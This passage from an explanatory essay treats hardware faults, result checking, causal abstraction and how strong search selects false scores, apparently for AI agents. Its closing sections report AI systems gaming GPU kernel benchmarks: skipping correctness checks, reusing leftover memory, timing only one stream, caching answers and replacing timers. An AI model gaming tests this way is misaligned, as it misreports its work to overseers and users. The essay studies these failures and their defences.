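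Larger primes need a tree of certificates, because the checker must also confirm that the listed factors are prime. One entry in *m127 certificate* covers 77,158,673,929, and a reader can begin to verify it by multiplying 2³ × 3³ × 7 × 73 × 699,053 and adding 1. *Pratt's Primality Certificates* includes a checking program and a formal proof that the method never certifies a composite number.

Finding a certificate usually takes much more work than checking it. *Primality record with ECPP* describes a certificate for a 109,297-digit prime, made by another method whose certificates are easier to check than to find. Since 2020, GIMPS's software has produced a proof with each new primality test, and GIMPS reports that checking the proof is more than 100 times faster than running the test again. The proofs also stop people from submitting forged results, which Gerbicz's original check could not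 do.

Certificates for AI calculations are at an earlier stage. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that divides a language model's calculation into chunks and proves that randomly chosen ones are correct. If there were 80 chunks and an auditor checked eight, a single wrong chunk would go undetected nine times out of ten. Checking all 80 would catch it but take more computation.

When a result comes with a certificate, the agent needs to trust only the checker, not the machine that computed the result. A short check leaves less time for a fault to occur, and the agent can easily repeat it on several different machines.

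### Recovery from any corrupted state

The methods so far reject bad results, while self-stabilization lets a system repair itself without detecting that anything is wrong. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, called a system self-stabilizing if it always reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of steps, whatever state it starts in and whatever order its parts act in.

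One of his designs is a ring of machines that take turns, for example to use a shared printer. Each machine stores a number and can read its left neighbour's number. Machine 0, whose left neighbour is the last machine in the ring, has the turn when the two numbers are equal, and it ends its turn by adding 1 to its own number (going back to 0 after the highest number). Any other machine has the turn when its number differs from its left neighbour's, and it ends its turn by copying that neighbour's number.

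Four machines each store a number from 0 to 3. If every machine stores 2, only machine 0 has the turn. If a fault changes the numbers to 2, 0, 3, 1, machines 1, 2 and 3 all have the turn at once. If machine 1 acts and then machine 2, the numbers become 2, 2, 2, 1, and only machine 3 has the turn. From then on, exactly one machine has it at a time.

This works from any starting numbers. The three machines other than machine 0 can hold at most three of the four numbers, so at least one number is missing from them. Machine 0 eventually reaches a missing number and cannot move again until every other machine has copied it in turn. Dijkstra left out his proofs, and Ghosh (1990), in *Understanding Self-Stabilization in Distributed Systems*, later analysed two of his three designs.

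The argument doesn't depend on what corrupted the numbers, so self-stabilization can help an agent that knows nothing about its hardware. But Dijkstra's design assumes that each machine still follows its rules. A fault that changes the program, or a defective core that always copies incorrectly, could prevent recovery. Faults must also stop for long enough for the ring to settle, and until then several machines may use the printer at once. That only spoils some printouts, but an agent that commits $10 billion while its state is corrupted may not be able to get the money back.

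The ring also works equally well in any legitimate state, whether its machines settle on 2 or on 3. An agent could run just as well with many different utility functions, but its designers chose only one. If a fault overwrites every copy of that function, no rule for returning to a legitimate state can recover it.

### Where checks fail

A checker also runs on hardware. Let h be the chance that a result is wrong, m the chance that the check misses a wrong result even when it runs correctly, and f the chance that a separate fault makes the checker accept a wrong result. If c is the chance of a common cause that both corrupts the result and makes the checker accept it, the chance of an undetected error is approximately

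$$c + h(m+f)$$

If h is 1.5% (the old error rate in the Mersenne search), m is one in a million and f is one in a billion, the second term is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, a million times smaller than h. But if c is one in a million, the total is about 10⁻⁶, and extra rounds of checking can't reduce it.

Napolean and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method confirms an error by recomputing the entry on the same GPU, so they exclude permanent faults that corrupt both calculations in the same way. They also exclude corrupted inputs, because two corrupted matrices can still be multiplied correctly. Running the check on a different machine would catch the permanent faults but not the corrupted inputs.

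For some calculations, no check takes less computation than repeating them. *Maverick* points out that Freivalds's check saves no computation when the task is to multiply a matrix by a single vector, as a language model does when it writes for one user. If the matrix stays the same, the agent can prepare part of the check once and reuse it. But the check then uses the same random vector each time, so if it misses a recurring error once, it will miss it every time.

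Judgements are even harder to check. If a fault changes a plan's score from 0.2 to 0.97, the agent can't detect the mistake from the new score alone. When the scoring program is a neural network, the agent can check each of its matrix products, which may cover most of the arithmetic. This wouldn't catch a Rowhammer flip that alters the stored score after the last check. The same kind of gap let MIT's gateway corrupt files. Proving that no better plan exists can be harder than scoring a given plan.

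Freivalds's check can also be fooled if whoever supplies C can predict r. *Seal, Then Sample* notes that the usual bound applies to a fixed wrong product, so the supplier must commit to C before the agent picks r. In the example above, someone who knew that r would be (1, 1) could return 40 and 53 in the second row instead of 43 and 50. Both pairs add up to 93, so the false product would pass. Gerbicz's check has a similar weakness, and *On the Gerbicz error check* shows how to prevent such forgeries by choosing random exponents after the other party has sent its saved numbers.

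This matters mainly when an adversary is involved, but the hardware also produces the random numbers. A timing leak could reveal r to an adversary, and a generator stuck at 0 would make every product pass the check. An agent that knew only its abstract machine would take 20 such passes as evidence that the chance of an error was less than one in a million.

### How much hardware knowledge each method needs

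The table gives the lowest of the four grades of hardware model that is enough for each method.

| Method | What the agent must know | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Freivalds's check in exact arithmetic, on a separate machine | How often the checker errs | Single error rate |
| Gerbicz check against accidental errors | How often errors occur, to decide how often to compare | Single error rate |
| Certificates, checked on a separate machine | How often the checker errs | Single error rate |
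| Checksums with rounded numbers | How large faults and rounding errors tend to be | Fault model |
| Any check on the machine that did the work | Which faults could affect both the result and the check | Fault model |
| Self-stabilization | That faults change stored numbers but not the rules, and eventually stop | Fault model |

None of these methods requires the agent to model charge, heat or particles. But an agent at the lowest grade, which assumes every step is correct, would have no reason to use them. The methods strongly support the view that an error rate or a short fault model is enough for calculations with a convenient mathematical structure. The support is weaker for low-precision arithmetic, where Napolean and colleagues missed almost half of the realistic faults with their first settings, until they measured what those faults did on a real GPU.

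## When an abstract model of a computer is accurate enough

People who trust an abstract model of a computer often say that it is accurate except at the margins. They could mean that it is wrong in very few runs, or that it is never wrong by much. A model can easily meet one standard and fail the other. Research on causal models defines both exactly.

### Two routes to one prediction

A causal model consists of variables and equations that determine each variable from the others. To intervene on a variable is to set its value directly and ignore its equation. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) asked when a detailed causal model and a coarser one can both describe the same system. For example, a physicist can describe a gas by the motion of every particle or by its temperature and pressure. To predict the effect of heating the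 gas, she can change the motion of the particles, work out what they do, and then compute the new temperature and pressure. She can also translate the heating into a change of temperature first and use only the gas laws. The coarse model is consistent with the detailed one if both methods give the same prediction for every intervention in a specified set.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, proposed a stricter condition for models without randomness. Let L(u, i) be the state that the detailed model reaches from background conditions u after intervention i, and let H be the coarse model. If τ translates states, τ_U translates background conditions and ω translates interventions, the condition is

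$$\tau\big(L(u,i)\big) = H\big(\tau_U(u),\,\omega(i)\big)$$

for every u and every i on the list. On the left, one intervenes and then translates. On the right, one translates and then intervenes.

Total cholesterol fails this test. Rubenstein and colleagues recount that some trials found raising it increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. The total combines LDL, which harms the heart, with HDL, which protects it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects. A model that contains only the total therefore cannot predict how such a diet will affect heart disease.

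Whether an abstract model is accurate enough depends as much on the list of interventions as on the translation. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups, in which a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. A coarse model that keeps only the groups' vote totals and the winner can handle any choice of advertisements, but changing voter 3's vote alone has no clear counterpart in that model. Similarly, nothing in a computer's abstract machine corresponds to a flip-flop whose output hovers between 0 and 1.

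### A memory row that changes its neighbour

Rowhammer is a small example. In the abstract machine, using memory row A leaves row B unchanged. In a more detailed model, a bit in B flips if a program uses A more than some threshold number of times between two refreshes, say 50,000. The translation from the detailed model to the abstract one keeps the bit in B and the fact that the program used A, but drops the number of uses.

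If B holds a 1 and a program uses A 20,000 times between refreshes, the detailed model and the abstract machine both predict that B still holds a 1. If the program uses A 60,000 times, the detailed model predicts a 0, but the abstract machine still predicts a 1. The abstract machine is therefore an exact abstraction for programs that use A at most 50,000 times between refreshes, and it fails for any list that includes a program above that limit.

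This example also shows why Beckers and Halpern wanted a stricter condition. The definition from Rubenstein and colleagues compares probabilities, and a convenient choice of probabilities can hide a large difference. If B is equally likely to start as a 0 or a 1, it is still equally likely to be either after 60,000 uses of A have flipped it. Comparing B's final probabilities therefore doesn't reveal that every such run has corrupted the bit. The stricter condition compares outcomes case by case, so it detects the difference between light and heavy use. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) instead avoids the problem by requiring consistency whatever the probabilities are.

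Engineers can make the abstract machine accurate by preventing the bit flips it leaves out. One defence refreshes endangered memory rows before nearby rows have been used enough times to flip their bits. The designers need to know this threshold for the weakest row, and it can differ tenfold between rows in the same section of a chip. It also changes between generations, and some chips made between 2018 and 2020 flip bits after about a tenth as many uses as chips from 2012 and 2013.

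### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

Suppose ordinary programs exceed T in one run in a billion, and count the error as 1 if B ends up wrong and 0 if it doesn't. The abstract machine's average error over the inputs that usually occur is then 10⁻⁹, so its average-case accuracy is excellent. Its worst-case accuracy is as low as possible, with an error of 1, because a program that uses A 60,000 times flips B on every run.

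*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines several measures of this kind. The strictest is the largest disagreement between the two routes over all interventions and background conditions. Another averages over background conditions but still takes the worst intervention. Averaging makes no difference here, since heavy use of A flips B under any background conditions.

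A third measure, which also averages over the ways someone might carry out a coarse intervention, gives 10⁻⁹. Beckers and colleagues motivate it with the example of a thermostat. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't worry that the heater will reach that average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, because a heater with a fan almost certainly won't. They say the point of an abstraction is often to exclude such rare cases.

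The thermostat example supports the defenders of the abstract machine only up to a point, because an agent chooses which programs to run. The third measure still takes the worst case over coarse interventions. If the coarse intervention is "use row A", almost every way of doing it is harmless, and the figure of one in a billion is right for someone who knows only that a program uses A. But if the intervention is "run this particular program" and the program uses A 60,000 times, every way of doing it corrupts B, so the error is 1 again.

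The average error also depends on the mix of programs. If one run in 1,000 exceeded T, the average error would be a million times higher on the same chips. A new program that repeatedly accesses a few rows could cause such a shift by accident. A search might also cause it by favouring plans whose scores were raised by an error.

The size of an error can matter more than its frequency. Suppose the scoring program from the running example returns 999,999,999 once in a billion runs and is otherwise correct. Its average error is about 1, as large as the full range of valid scores. If the agent replaces any score above 1 with 1, the average error falls to at most 10⁻⁹. Beckers and colleagues let whoever uses the model choose the distance. They also define a measure that gives the probability that the error reaches a chosen size, for people who care only about serious mistakes.

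Critics and defenders of the abstract model can both be right, because a single program that breaks the abstraction is evidence of the model's maximum error, while decades of ordinary computing are evidence of its average error. To make decisions, an agent needs the average error over the runs it will make, weighted by the harm each error would do. This is probably close to the ordinary average for an agent that plans delivery routes with standard software, but the worst case is a much better guide for an agent that runs programs supplied by an attacker.

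### Errors that cross levels

John Wentworth's post *Examples of Causal Abstraction* treats the levels of a computer, from electric fields up to software, as a series of causal abstractions. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that exact transformations combine, so if each level fits the one below exactly, the top level also fits the bottom one exactly.

Approximate levels of abstraction are harder to combine than exact ones. Beckers and colleagues show that the size of an error in a detailed model can change when the error is translated into coarse terms, by a factor that depends on the translation. Without noise margins, for example, an error of 0.01 volts right at a threshold could turn a 0 into a 1.

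All these definitions compare one model with another, so they can't show that the detailed model fits the actual chip. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Implementation*, Wiggershaus makes a related distinction between compiling a C program into machine code, which relates one string of symbols to another, and the last step, which relates symbols to the states of a physical object. Only measurement can establish what the chip does, even if the compiler has been proved correct.

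Even the detailed model of rows A and B is incomplete. Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a new effect, ColumnDisturb, in ordinary commercial memory chips. A program that repeatedly opens one row, or keeps it open, can flip bits in other rows that share its columns (the wires that run across the rows). A single row can disturb cells in up to 3,072 rows, whereas Rowhammer affects only a few neighbouring ones. A fault model that listed only neighbouring rows would omit most of these flips.

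An agent could add such effects to its model without adding the physics behind them. In a draft, Naseredini and Berger ask whether a small addition to the standard mathematical description of a programming language can represent Rowhammer. They point out that existing methods for proving that programs keep data separate would need to change, because a memory access could then have random effects elsewhere.

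### What survives at a distance

Causal abstraction provides a test for coarse models but doesn't explain why so many of them pass. Wentworth's explanation is that a good abstraction keeps only the information relevant to distant parts of the system. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, he gives the example of typing "4+3" into Python. The exact voltages in the processor's arithmetic circuits affect anything more than a few microns away only through the numbers they represent.

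*Public Static*, his more formal account, uses the example of a NAND gate. The gate treats 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts as the same 0, though noise very occasionally makes the output wrong. Let X be the voltages in one piece of circuitry, f(X) the bits they represent and Y anything far away on the chip. Wentworth's condition is

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$$

Someone who already knows a computer's bits learns nothing more about a distant part of the system from the exact voltages, because noisy components in between have wiped out the extra detail. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* argues that keeping only the information that survives this noise is equivalent to keeping information that appears in many places. For example, one can learn a gear's speed from any patch of its metal.

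On this account, low-level detail should matter mainly to things physically close to it. Rowhammer fits, since the memory row that is repeatedly accessed and the row whose bits flip are neighbours. Detail should also matter farther away when something preserves it, as the cache does in a timing leak.

A flipped bit can affect distant results too, but those results still depend only on the bits, so Wentworth's condition holds. The flip does violate the abstract machine's rule for how the bits change. An agent could therefore be right to ignore exact voltages when it predicts distant events and still be wrong about what its program will do.

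A reader of *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* was unsure how Rowhammer fits into the theory. Part of the answer may be that Wentworth averages over the likely voltages of nearby wires, while a program that repeatedly accesses one row of memory creates very unlikely conditions nearby. *Public Static* makes a similar allowance for interventions, with a weaker version of the theory that requires the coarse model to hold only for randomly sampled detailed states. Nobody expects fluid dynamics to work, for example, if someone pushes all the molecules in a region into one corner. Like any average-case standard, Wentworth's account can therefore accept a model that fails in unlikely states.

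ColumnDisturb raises a further difficulty because memory cells more than a thousand rows apart can interfere with each other through a shared wire. To predict which details matter, an agent has to know how the memory is wired, and the abstract machine doesn't include that.

### How an agent could discover that its model fails

Suppose an agent knows only the abstract machine. It writes a 1 to row B but reads back a 0. It will probably suspect a software bug first, which is usually sensible. If it is certain that the abstract machine is accurate, it will never suspect anything else.

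Even a small doubt about the abstract machine can correct this. Suppose the agent starts with a one in 1,000 chance that a bug overwrites B and a one in a million chance that using A disturbs B. If both would explain the flip equally well, the bug is still 1,000 times more likely after the flip. The agent then writes a new program with the same pattern of memory access, and B flips again. If bugs in separately written programs are independent and the hardware effect is reliable, the two explanations are now about equally likely. After a third program gives the same result, the hardware explanation is about 1,000 times more likely.

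The first flip is hard to notice. At one flip per billion runs, an agent that makes a million runs a day would wait about 1,000 days on average for a flip, and would have a 69% chance of seeing none in the first year. Noticing it would also require the agent to read the damaged row and remember what should be there. The more accurate the abstract machine is on average, the longer an agent takes to discover its flaws through ordinary experience, even if the machine's worst-case error is 1.

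Deliberate tests are much faster. The agent could fill the memory with a known pattern, read one row 100 times, then 10,000 times, then a million times, and read everything back. This would vary the number of reads, which is irrelevant in the abstract machine. The agent wouldn't need a theory of electric charge, but a simple version of the test could easily miss the problem. The cache would serve most of the repeated reads without touching the row, so B would never flip and the agent would wrongly conclude that its memory was safe. If it read back only the neighbouring rows, it would also miss most of the flips that ColumnDisturb causes.

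Timing leaks are harder to notice. An abstract machine that leaves out time makes no predictions about it, so no timing measurement can contradict it. The agent would have to record how long its operations take, see that the same read is sometimes much slower, and wonder why.

Reading is the easiest way to learn about known hardware flaws. Researchers described Rowhammer publicly in 2014, and a capable agent can learn computer engineering from books and papers, just as it learns chemistry or law. This is a good reply to the claim that an agent that starts with only the abstract machine must remain ignorant of its hardware, as long as the agent can revise its beliefs about its own machine.

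The reply doesn't cover an agent that learns about computers in general but is designed to treat its own results as exact. Such an agent could explain Rowhammer correctly and still choose the peculiar world w\* because its score was 999,999,999. To avoid this error, the agent has to recognise that its own scores are stored in the kind of memory chips it has learned about, and its planner has to be able to act on that.

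Reading also can't reveal effects that nobody has discovered yet. Yüksel and colleagues reported ColumnDisturb 11 years after the first Rowhammer paper, and found it in chips that were already on the market. An agent that had read everything published by the end of 2024 would have had to discover the effect by experiment, or at least allow some probability for unknown faults.

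## Whether strong optimization concentrates on the gaps beneath an abstraction

An agent that compares many plans picks the one with the highest score, and a hardware error can give a plan a high score. An error rate that is harmless in a single calculation may therefore matter a great deal in a search. In *chantiel's shortform* on LessWrong, the user chantiel described this as a possible danger of advanced AI, and another user, Vladimir Nesov, disputed it.

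### The dispute

The running example comes from chantiel. A powerful search might find a world, w\*, for which Rowhammer makes bug-free code return an enormous score, and the agent would then try to make that world real. Chantiel added that an agent's beliefs could go wrong in the same way. A program searching for an accurate model of the world could settle on one whose description makes the hardware report that the model is certainly correct.

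Nesov first thought the agent was changing its own utility function, and replied that an agent has no motive to do so, because a future in which it pursues something else is bad by its current utility function. But in chantiel's scenario, the agent only gives its scoring program an unusual input, and the code stays the same. Any other copy of the program on equally vulnerable hardware would return the same false score for that input.

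Nesov then asked whether the agent would prefer world X, where it keeps the flawed scoring program, or world Y, where it has a sound one. The flawed program misjudges only w\*, so it scores X and Y correctly and rates Y higher. The agent therefore has a reason to repair itself. Chantiel accepted this for an agent that hasn't yet found w\*. But once an agent has scored w\* at 999,999,999, every other plan looks far worse, including repairing the scoring program.

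Nesov also thought that such faults would rarely arise on their own, since a natural fault would most likely crash the system or break something unimportant. An agent could make them even rarer with redundant hardware and extra checks, such as known values placed in memory to detect overwrites. It could also compare several versions of its program, each built with different random low-level choices. In reply, chantiel argued that the agent must think of the problem and finish the repair before its search reaches a bad input, and that a more powerful agent might do both sooner. Even so, chantiel guessed that it would probably turn out fine.

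### How a search multiplies a rare error

Let q be the share of candidates for which the hardware returns a false score high enough to win. If a search draws N candidates independently, the chance that it returns one of these is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

The table takes q to be one in a trillion.

| Candidates | Chance that a random pick has a false score | Chance that the highest score is false |
|---|---|---|
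| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |
| 1 billion | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% |
| 100 billion | 1 in a trillion | 9.5% |
| 1 trillion | 1 in a trillion | 63% |
| 10 trillion | 1 in a trillion | 99.995% |

The hardware is equally reliable in every row, and only the optimization pressure changes. A program that scores a million plans a second reaches a trillion in under 12 days. Nearly all of its scores are correct at that point, but the one it has kept is probably false.

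One in a trillion is only an illustration, and q may be zero for some faults and programs. The argument also requires that the agent score its candidates on the flawed hardware, that the fault recur if the agent scores the same candidate again, and that the false score beat every true one.

### Scoring candidates on flawed hardware

Another participant in the discussion distinguished between the specification S, the hardware's answer H, and the version of the utility function that the agent passes to its search procedure. This participant argued that designers who pass H have made a mistake, because they want the agent to maximize S. Chantiel agreed but knew of no planning method that avoids the mistake, since standard methods take a function as input and call it. An agent could search for a safer function to pass, but it would have to judge the alternatives with the flawed one.

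So the condition holds for almost any agent that scores plans one at a time. But designers can rule out some faults. A world's description can trigger Rowhammer only if the scoring program's pattern of memory access depends on that description. Constant-time programming, which cryptographers use to prevent timing leaks, removes this dependence for secret data. A scoring program written this way would access memory in the same order for every world, so no world could disturb a row that the others don't. Many neural networks already come close to this because they perform the same sequence of matrix multiplications on every input, though others send different inputs through different parts of the network.

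Defects that depend on the values being computed would remain. One of ByteDance's faulty GPUs multiplied incorrectly only for inputs in certain ranges. Spreading a search over many machines makes it more likely to include such a device. At Alibaba Cloud's rate of one faulty processor in 29,000, a search on a single processor has a 0.003% chance of running on a defective one, while a search on 10,000 processors has about a 29% chance of including at least one. If the agent simply takes the highest score from the whole fleet, it can select an erroneously high score from one defective processor even when all the others work correctly.

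### Scoring the winner again

If an agent scores each plan only once, a stray particle can make a bad plan win by raising its score. Scoring the winner again removes almost all of this risk and takes only one more evaluation. In the search over a trillion candidates, a false winner appears 63% of the time, but an independent second error would raise the same plan's score only about once in a trillion rescorings.

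If the cause is Rowhammer or a defective circuit, the same machine may return the same false score. Let r be the chance that a candidate with a winning false score on one machine also gets one on a second machine. The chance that some candidate gets a false winning score on both is

$$1-(1-qr)^N$$

If r is one in a million, a second machine lowers the risk in a search over a trillion candidates from 63% to one in a million. The search would have to compare 10¹⁸ candidates to bring the risk back to 63%.

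For Rowhammer, r is probably small, because manufacturing differences make different rows weak on different chips. Nesov's varied builds should have a similar effect, since they can store the same data at different addresses. But if the mistake is in a processor's design, r is close to 1 for any two processors of that design, and a second one adds almost nothing. The same is true of a software bug that every version of the program contains.

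The agent must also respond well when the machines disagree. A search over 10¹⁵ candidates would produce about 1,000 false winners. An agent that simply moved on to the next plan after each rejection would have to go through all of them before reaching a genuine winner. With r at one in a million, the chance that at least one of them also fools the second machine is about 0.1%. If the agent instead responded to each rejection by searching over more candidates, it would be selecting for plans that fool both machines. It would do better to treat a run of rejections as evidence that one of the machines is faulty, and stop using that machine.

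### Whether the false score wins

Most single-bit errors in a stored score wouldn't affect the outcome of a search. Suppose a plan has a score of 0.2, stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, and the best correctly scored plan has 0.93. Flipping any one of the 23 fraction bits leaves the score between 0.125 and 0.25, and flipping the sign bit gives −0.2. Flipping one of the eight exponent bits makes the score much smaller in five cases, raises it to 0.4 or 0.8 in two, and raises it to an absurd value of about 6.8 × 10³⁷ in one. Only that last flip, out of the 32 possible, would make the plan win.

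An agent that rejects any score above 1 would catch this error. Replacing such a score with 1 keeps the average error low, but it would be a mistake in a search because 1 still beats 0.93.

An error earlier in the calculation could produce a plausible score such as 0.97. The rarer good plans are, the more likely it is that the winning score is false. Suppose a fault gives one candidate in a trillion a random score between 0 and 1, so that 3% of the false scores are above 0.97. If one candidate in a million has a true score above 0.97, only about one in 33 million of the scores above 0.97 is false. If only one candidate in 10¹⁵ does, about 97% of them are false. High scores from the same hardware are therefore much less trustworthy on hard problems, where excellent plans are extremely rare, than on easy ones.

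If false scores have the same distribution as true ones, a false score is no more likely than any other to be the highest, so the winner is false with probability q however many candidates the search compares.

An agent can use such figures to correct its choice. If 97% of scores above 0.97 are false and a typical plan is worth 0.2, a plan with an unconfirmed score in that range has an expected value of about 0.23, so a plan with a confirmed score of 0.93 is much better. To make this correction, the agent needs an error rate and a rough idea of how true and false scores are distributed, but it doesn't need a description of its transistors. It also has to treat H as a measurement of S. The agent chantiel describes can't make the correction because it treats whatever number the machine returns as the utility itself.

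### Whether the repair comes in time

Suppose an agent scores a million candidates a second and takes a day to think of the hardware problem and fix it. It scores about 86 billion candidates in that time. With q at one in a trillion, it has about an 8% chance of finding a false winner before it finishes the repair.

An agent ten times faster at both tasks has the same 8% chance, because it still scores 86 billion candidates before the repair. This supports the claim that intelligence alone doesn't ensure the repair comes first. Chantiel also suggested that an AI might be very good at narrow technical searches but slower to realise it should check its hardware. Such an agent would score more candidates before the repair and face a higher risk.

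But designers can install range checks, varied builds and a second machine before the agent runs its first search, so the objection about timing applies only to protections the agent has to invent for itself. There may still be hardware effects the designers don't know about, as nobody knew about ColumnDisturb until recently. Comparing different machines can catch some of these without anyone knowing the cause.

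A commenter on chantiel's shortform attributed at least 80% of the risk of a badly behaved AI to the possibility that nobody works out how to build an aligned one, and most of the remainder to mistakes in training or programming. The commenter expected accidental hardware faults to contribute very little, because most of them crash the running program and Rowhammer is mainly a deliberate attack. These percentages are one person's guess, though the ranking seems reasonable. Chantiel answered that an AI is far more likely than an ordinary program to run into a hardware flaw of this kind. The selection arithmetic supports this, since most ordinary programs don't compare a trillion results and act on the most extreme one, but it doesn't show that the hardware risk is large compared with the others.

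### Blind search and planning

In the same discussion, a participant claimed that a search can't find hardware flaws if it only calls the scoring program, because it gets back only the results and would need the hardware's design and the ability to analyse it. This is true of planning, in which an agent uses a model to work out which input would cause a chosen effect. But a blind search, which tries candidates without any model of why they score as they do, can find a hardware flaw, though only by chance.

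Suppose a world's description triggers a fault only if 40 yes-or-no features all have the right values. A random description has all 40 right with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so a blind search would need about a trillion attempts. If each correct feature raised the score a little, a search that changed one feature at a time and kept the improvements would need only about 40 tests.

Rowhammer may offer no such gradual improvement. If a bit flips only after 50,000 accesses to a neighbouring row, a description that causes 40,000 accesses gets the same score as one that causes none, so the scores can't guide the search until it crosses the threshold. An agent with a model of the memory rows and their thresholds could work out a suitable description and confirm it with a few tests, though it would need detailed knowledge of the particular chip.

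A hardware model therefore helps an agent both to avoid leaks and to exploit them. An agent whose goal is S can use the model to recognise that w\*'s score is false and discard it, while an agent that aims for a high H, or is rewarded for one in training, can use the same model to construct w\*. Keeping an agent ignorant of its hardware would prevent deliberate exploitation but not accidental discovery. It would also be difficult with a capable agent, which can read published papers about Rowhammer.

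This weakens the simplest argument for modelling hardware, that knowing more about the physics makes an agent safer. A detailed model makes the agent more capable of whatever it is trying to do. The protection comes from using the model with the goal of getting the right answer, and a short fault model may be enough for that.

### Goodhart's law

Chantiel called the problem an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. For example, a school that rewards teachers for test results may raise scores without educating its pupils better. In the hardware case, H is the measure and S is the goal.

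Demski and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law and credit them to a 2018 paper by Manheim and Garrabrant. In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the option with the highest measure partly selects for high noise. In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches unusual cases in which the measure and the goal no longer correlate. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the other two. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, and adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone games the measure.

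Errors from stray particles resemble the regressional kind, because they can raise the score of any plan, whatever its content. Scoring the plan again usually removes the error. The error for w\* under Rowhammer is extremal, because the description of w\* causes a pattern of memory access that other descriptions don't, and H then no longer follows S. An engineer could compare H with S on a million ordinary worlds, find perfect agreement and still have no warning about w\*. Demski and Garrabrant consider the extremal kind especially hard to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as optimization gets stronger. They think the regressional kind is the easiest to deal with, since an agent can use Bayes' rule to allow for noise.

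Strong optimization isn't dangerous for every imperfect measure. Suppose H never differs from S by more than ε for any candidate. The true value of the chosen plan is at least its H minus ε. Its H is at least as high as the H of the truly best plan, which is at least that plan's S minus ε. Therefore

$$S(\text{chosen}) \;\geq\; S(\text{best}) - 2\varepsilon$$

The bound doesn't depend on the number of candidates. If rounding never changes a score by more than a millionth, the agent loses at most two millionths by trusting H, even after a trillion comparisons. A measure is therefore safe to optimize if its worst-case error is small, but good average accuracy may not be enough.

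El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens without such a bound. They prove that the severity of Goodhart's law depends on how common very large discrepancies between measure and goal are, which is described by the tail of the discrepancy's distribution. Optimizing the measure too far doesn't help the goal in the weak version of the law and harms it in the strong version, which long tails make more likely.

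Hardware errors can have a very long tail, since one flipped exponent bit can multiply a number by more than 10³⁸. Rejecting impossible scores cuts off most of the tail. The remaining errors can still be as large as 1, the whole range of valid scores, so the agent also needs to check winners with plausible scores.

### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

In the best-known case of a search that exploited physics, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution in 1996 to configure 100 cells of a programmable chip. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one without a clock. Some of the cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he disabled them. It also worked worse in another part of the chip. So a blind search can use effects that the digital description leaves out. But the circuit did distinguish the tones,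 so its score was accurate. It also lacked the clock that keeps ordinary digital circuits predictable.

### False speed-ups in GPU code

More recent evidence comes from language models that try to write faster kernels, which are small programs that run on a GPU. A test measures how long each kernel takes and checks its output against a slower reference program. The goal is a kernel that is fast and correct, but the score comes from the test.

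In February 2025 Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which writes GPU programs called kernels for Nvidia's CUDA platform, and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found that some of these speed-ups were false. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels skip the correctness check.

*Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write kernels, found a flaw in KernelBench, a widely used test. The test ran the reference program first and then let the new kernel reuse the memory that held the reference program's output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer could therefore pass, because the rest of the correct answer was already there. The mistake was to treat reused memory as blank, which is a gap beneath a software abstraction rather than a hardware fault.

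In *CUDA-L1* (2025), reinforcement learning produced kernels that exploited the timer. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at once, but the test timed only the main one. Of 250 generated kernels, 82 (32.8%) put work on extra streams, so the timer stopped before the work was finished. This produced an apparent overall speed-up of 18 times. Waiting for every stream to finish before stopping the timer closes this gap.

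In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe a test set of 235 problems from Nvidia. They flagged 14.5% of the submissions by AI agents for similar tricks. Some kernels saved the answer during the correctness check and returned the saved copy during timing. Others returned an object that did the calculation only when the test compared it with the correct answer. Some replaced the timing function. All of these tricks exploit software and work without the GPU malfunctioning.

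The Nvidia test also keeps physical effects from distorting its scores by locking the GPU's clock speed and clearing the cache before each timed run. Otherwise, a kernel could appear fast just because its data was already in the cache. Lin and colleagues needed to know that clock speed and cache contents affect timing, but they didn't need a model of the transistors.

They also use a simple hardware model to identify impossible results. A kernel can't finish faster than the GPU can do the necessary arithmetic or move the necessary data, so the minimum time is

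$$T_{\text{min}}=\max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

In one of Lin and colleagues' problems, the kernel must move about 126 megabytes, which takes at least 0.016 milliseconds at 8 terabytes a second. The arithmetic takes longer, so the overall minimum is 0.06 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish in 0.01 milliseconds, the test has probably mismeasured it or the calculated minimum is wrong, and they treat the result as a reason to investigate both possibilities. The calculation uses only the size of the data, so it can miss legitimate shortcuts when the data contains repeated values. It also can't detect a false time above the minimum.

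Cheating continues in newer models. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tested seven leading language models and found that they often wrote shortcuts that worked only for particular input values. When the benchmark switched to a faster, more realistic baseline, the overall speed-up of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, which means its kernels were slower than the standard software. The drop came from the change in baseline, so it doesn't measure how much the model cheated. *KernelBench-Verified* also warns that letting models revise their kernels after learning which hidden tests they failed could help them fit those tests without fixing the underlying bug.

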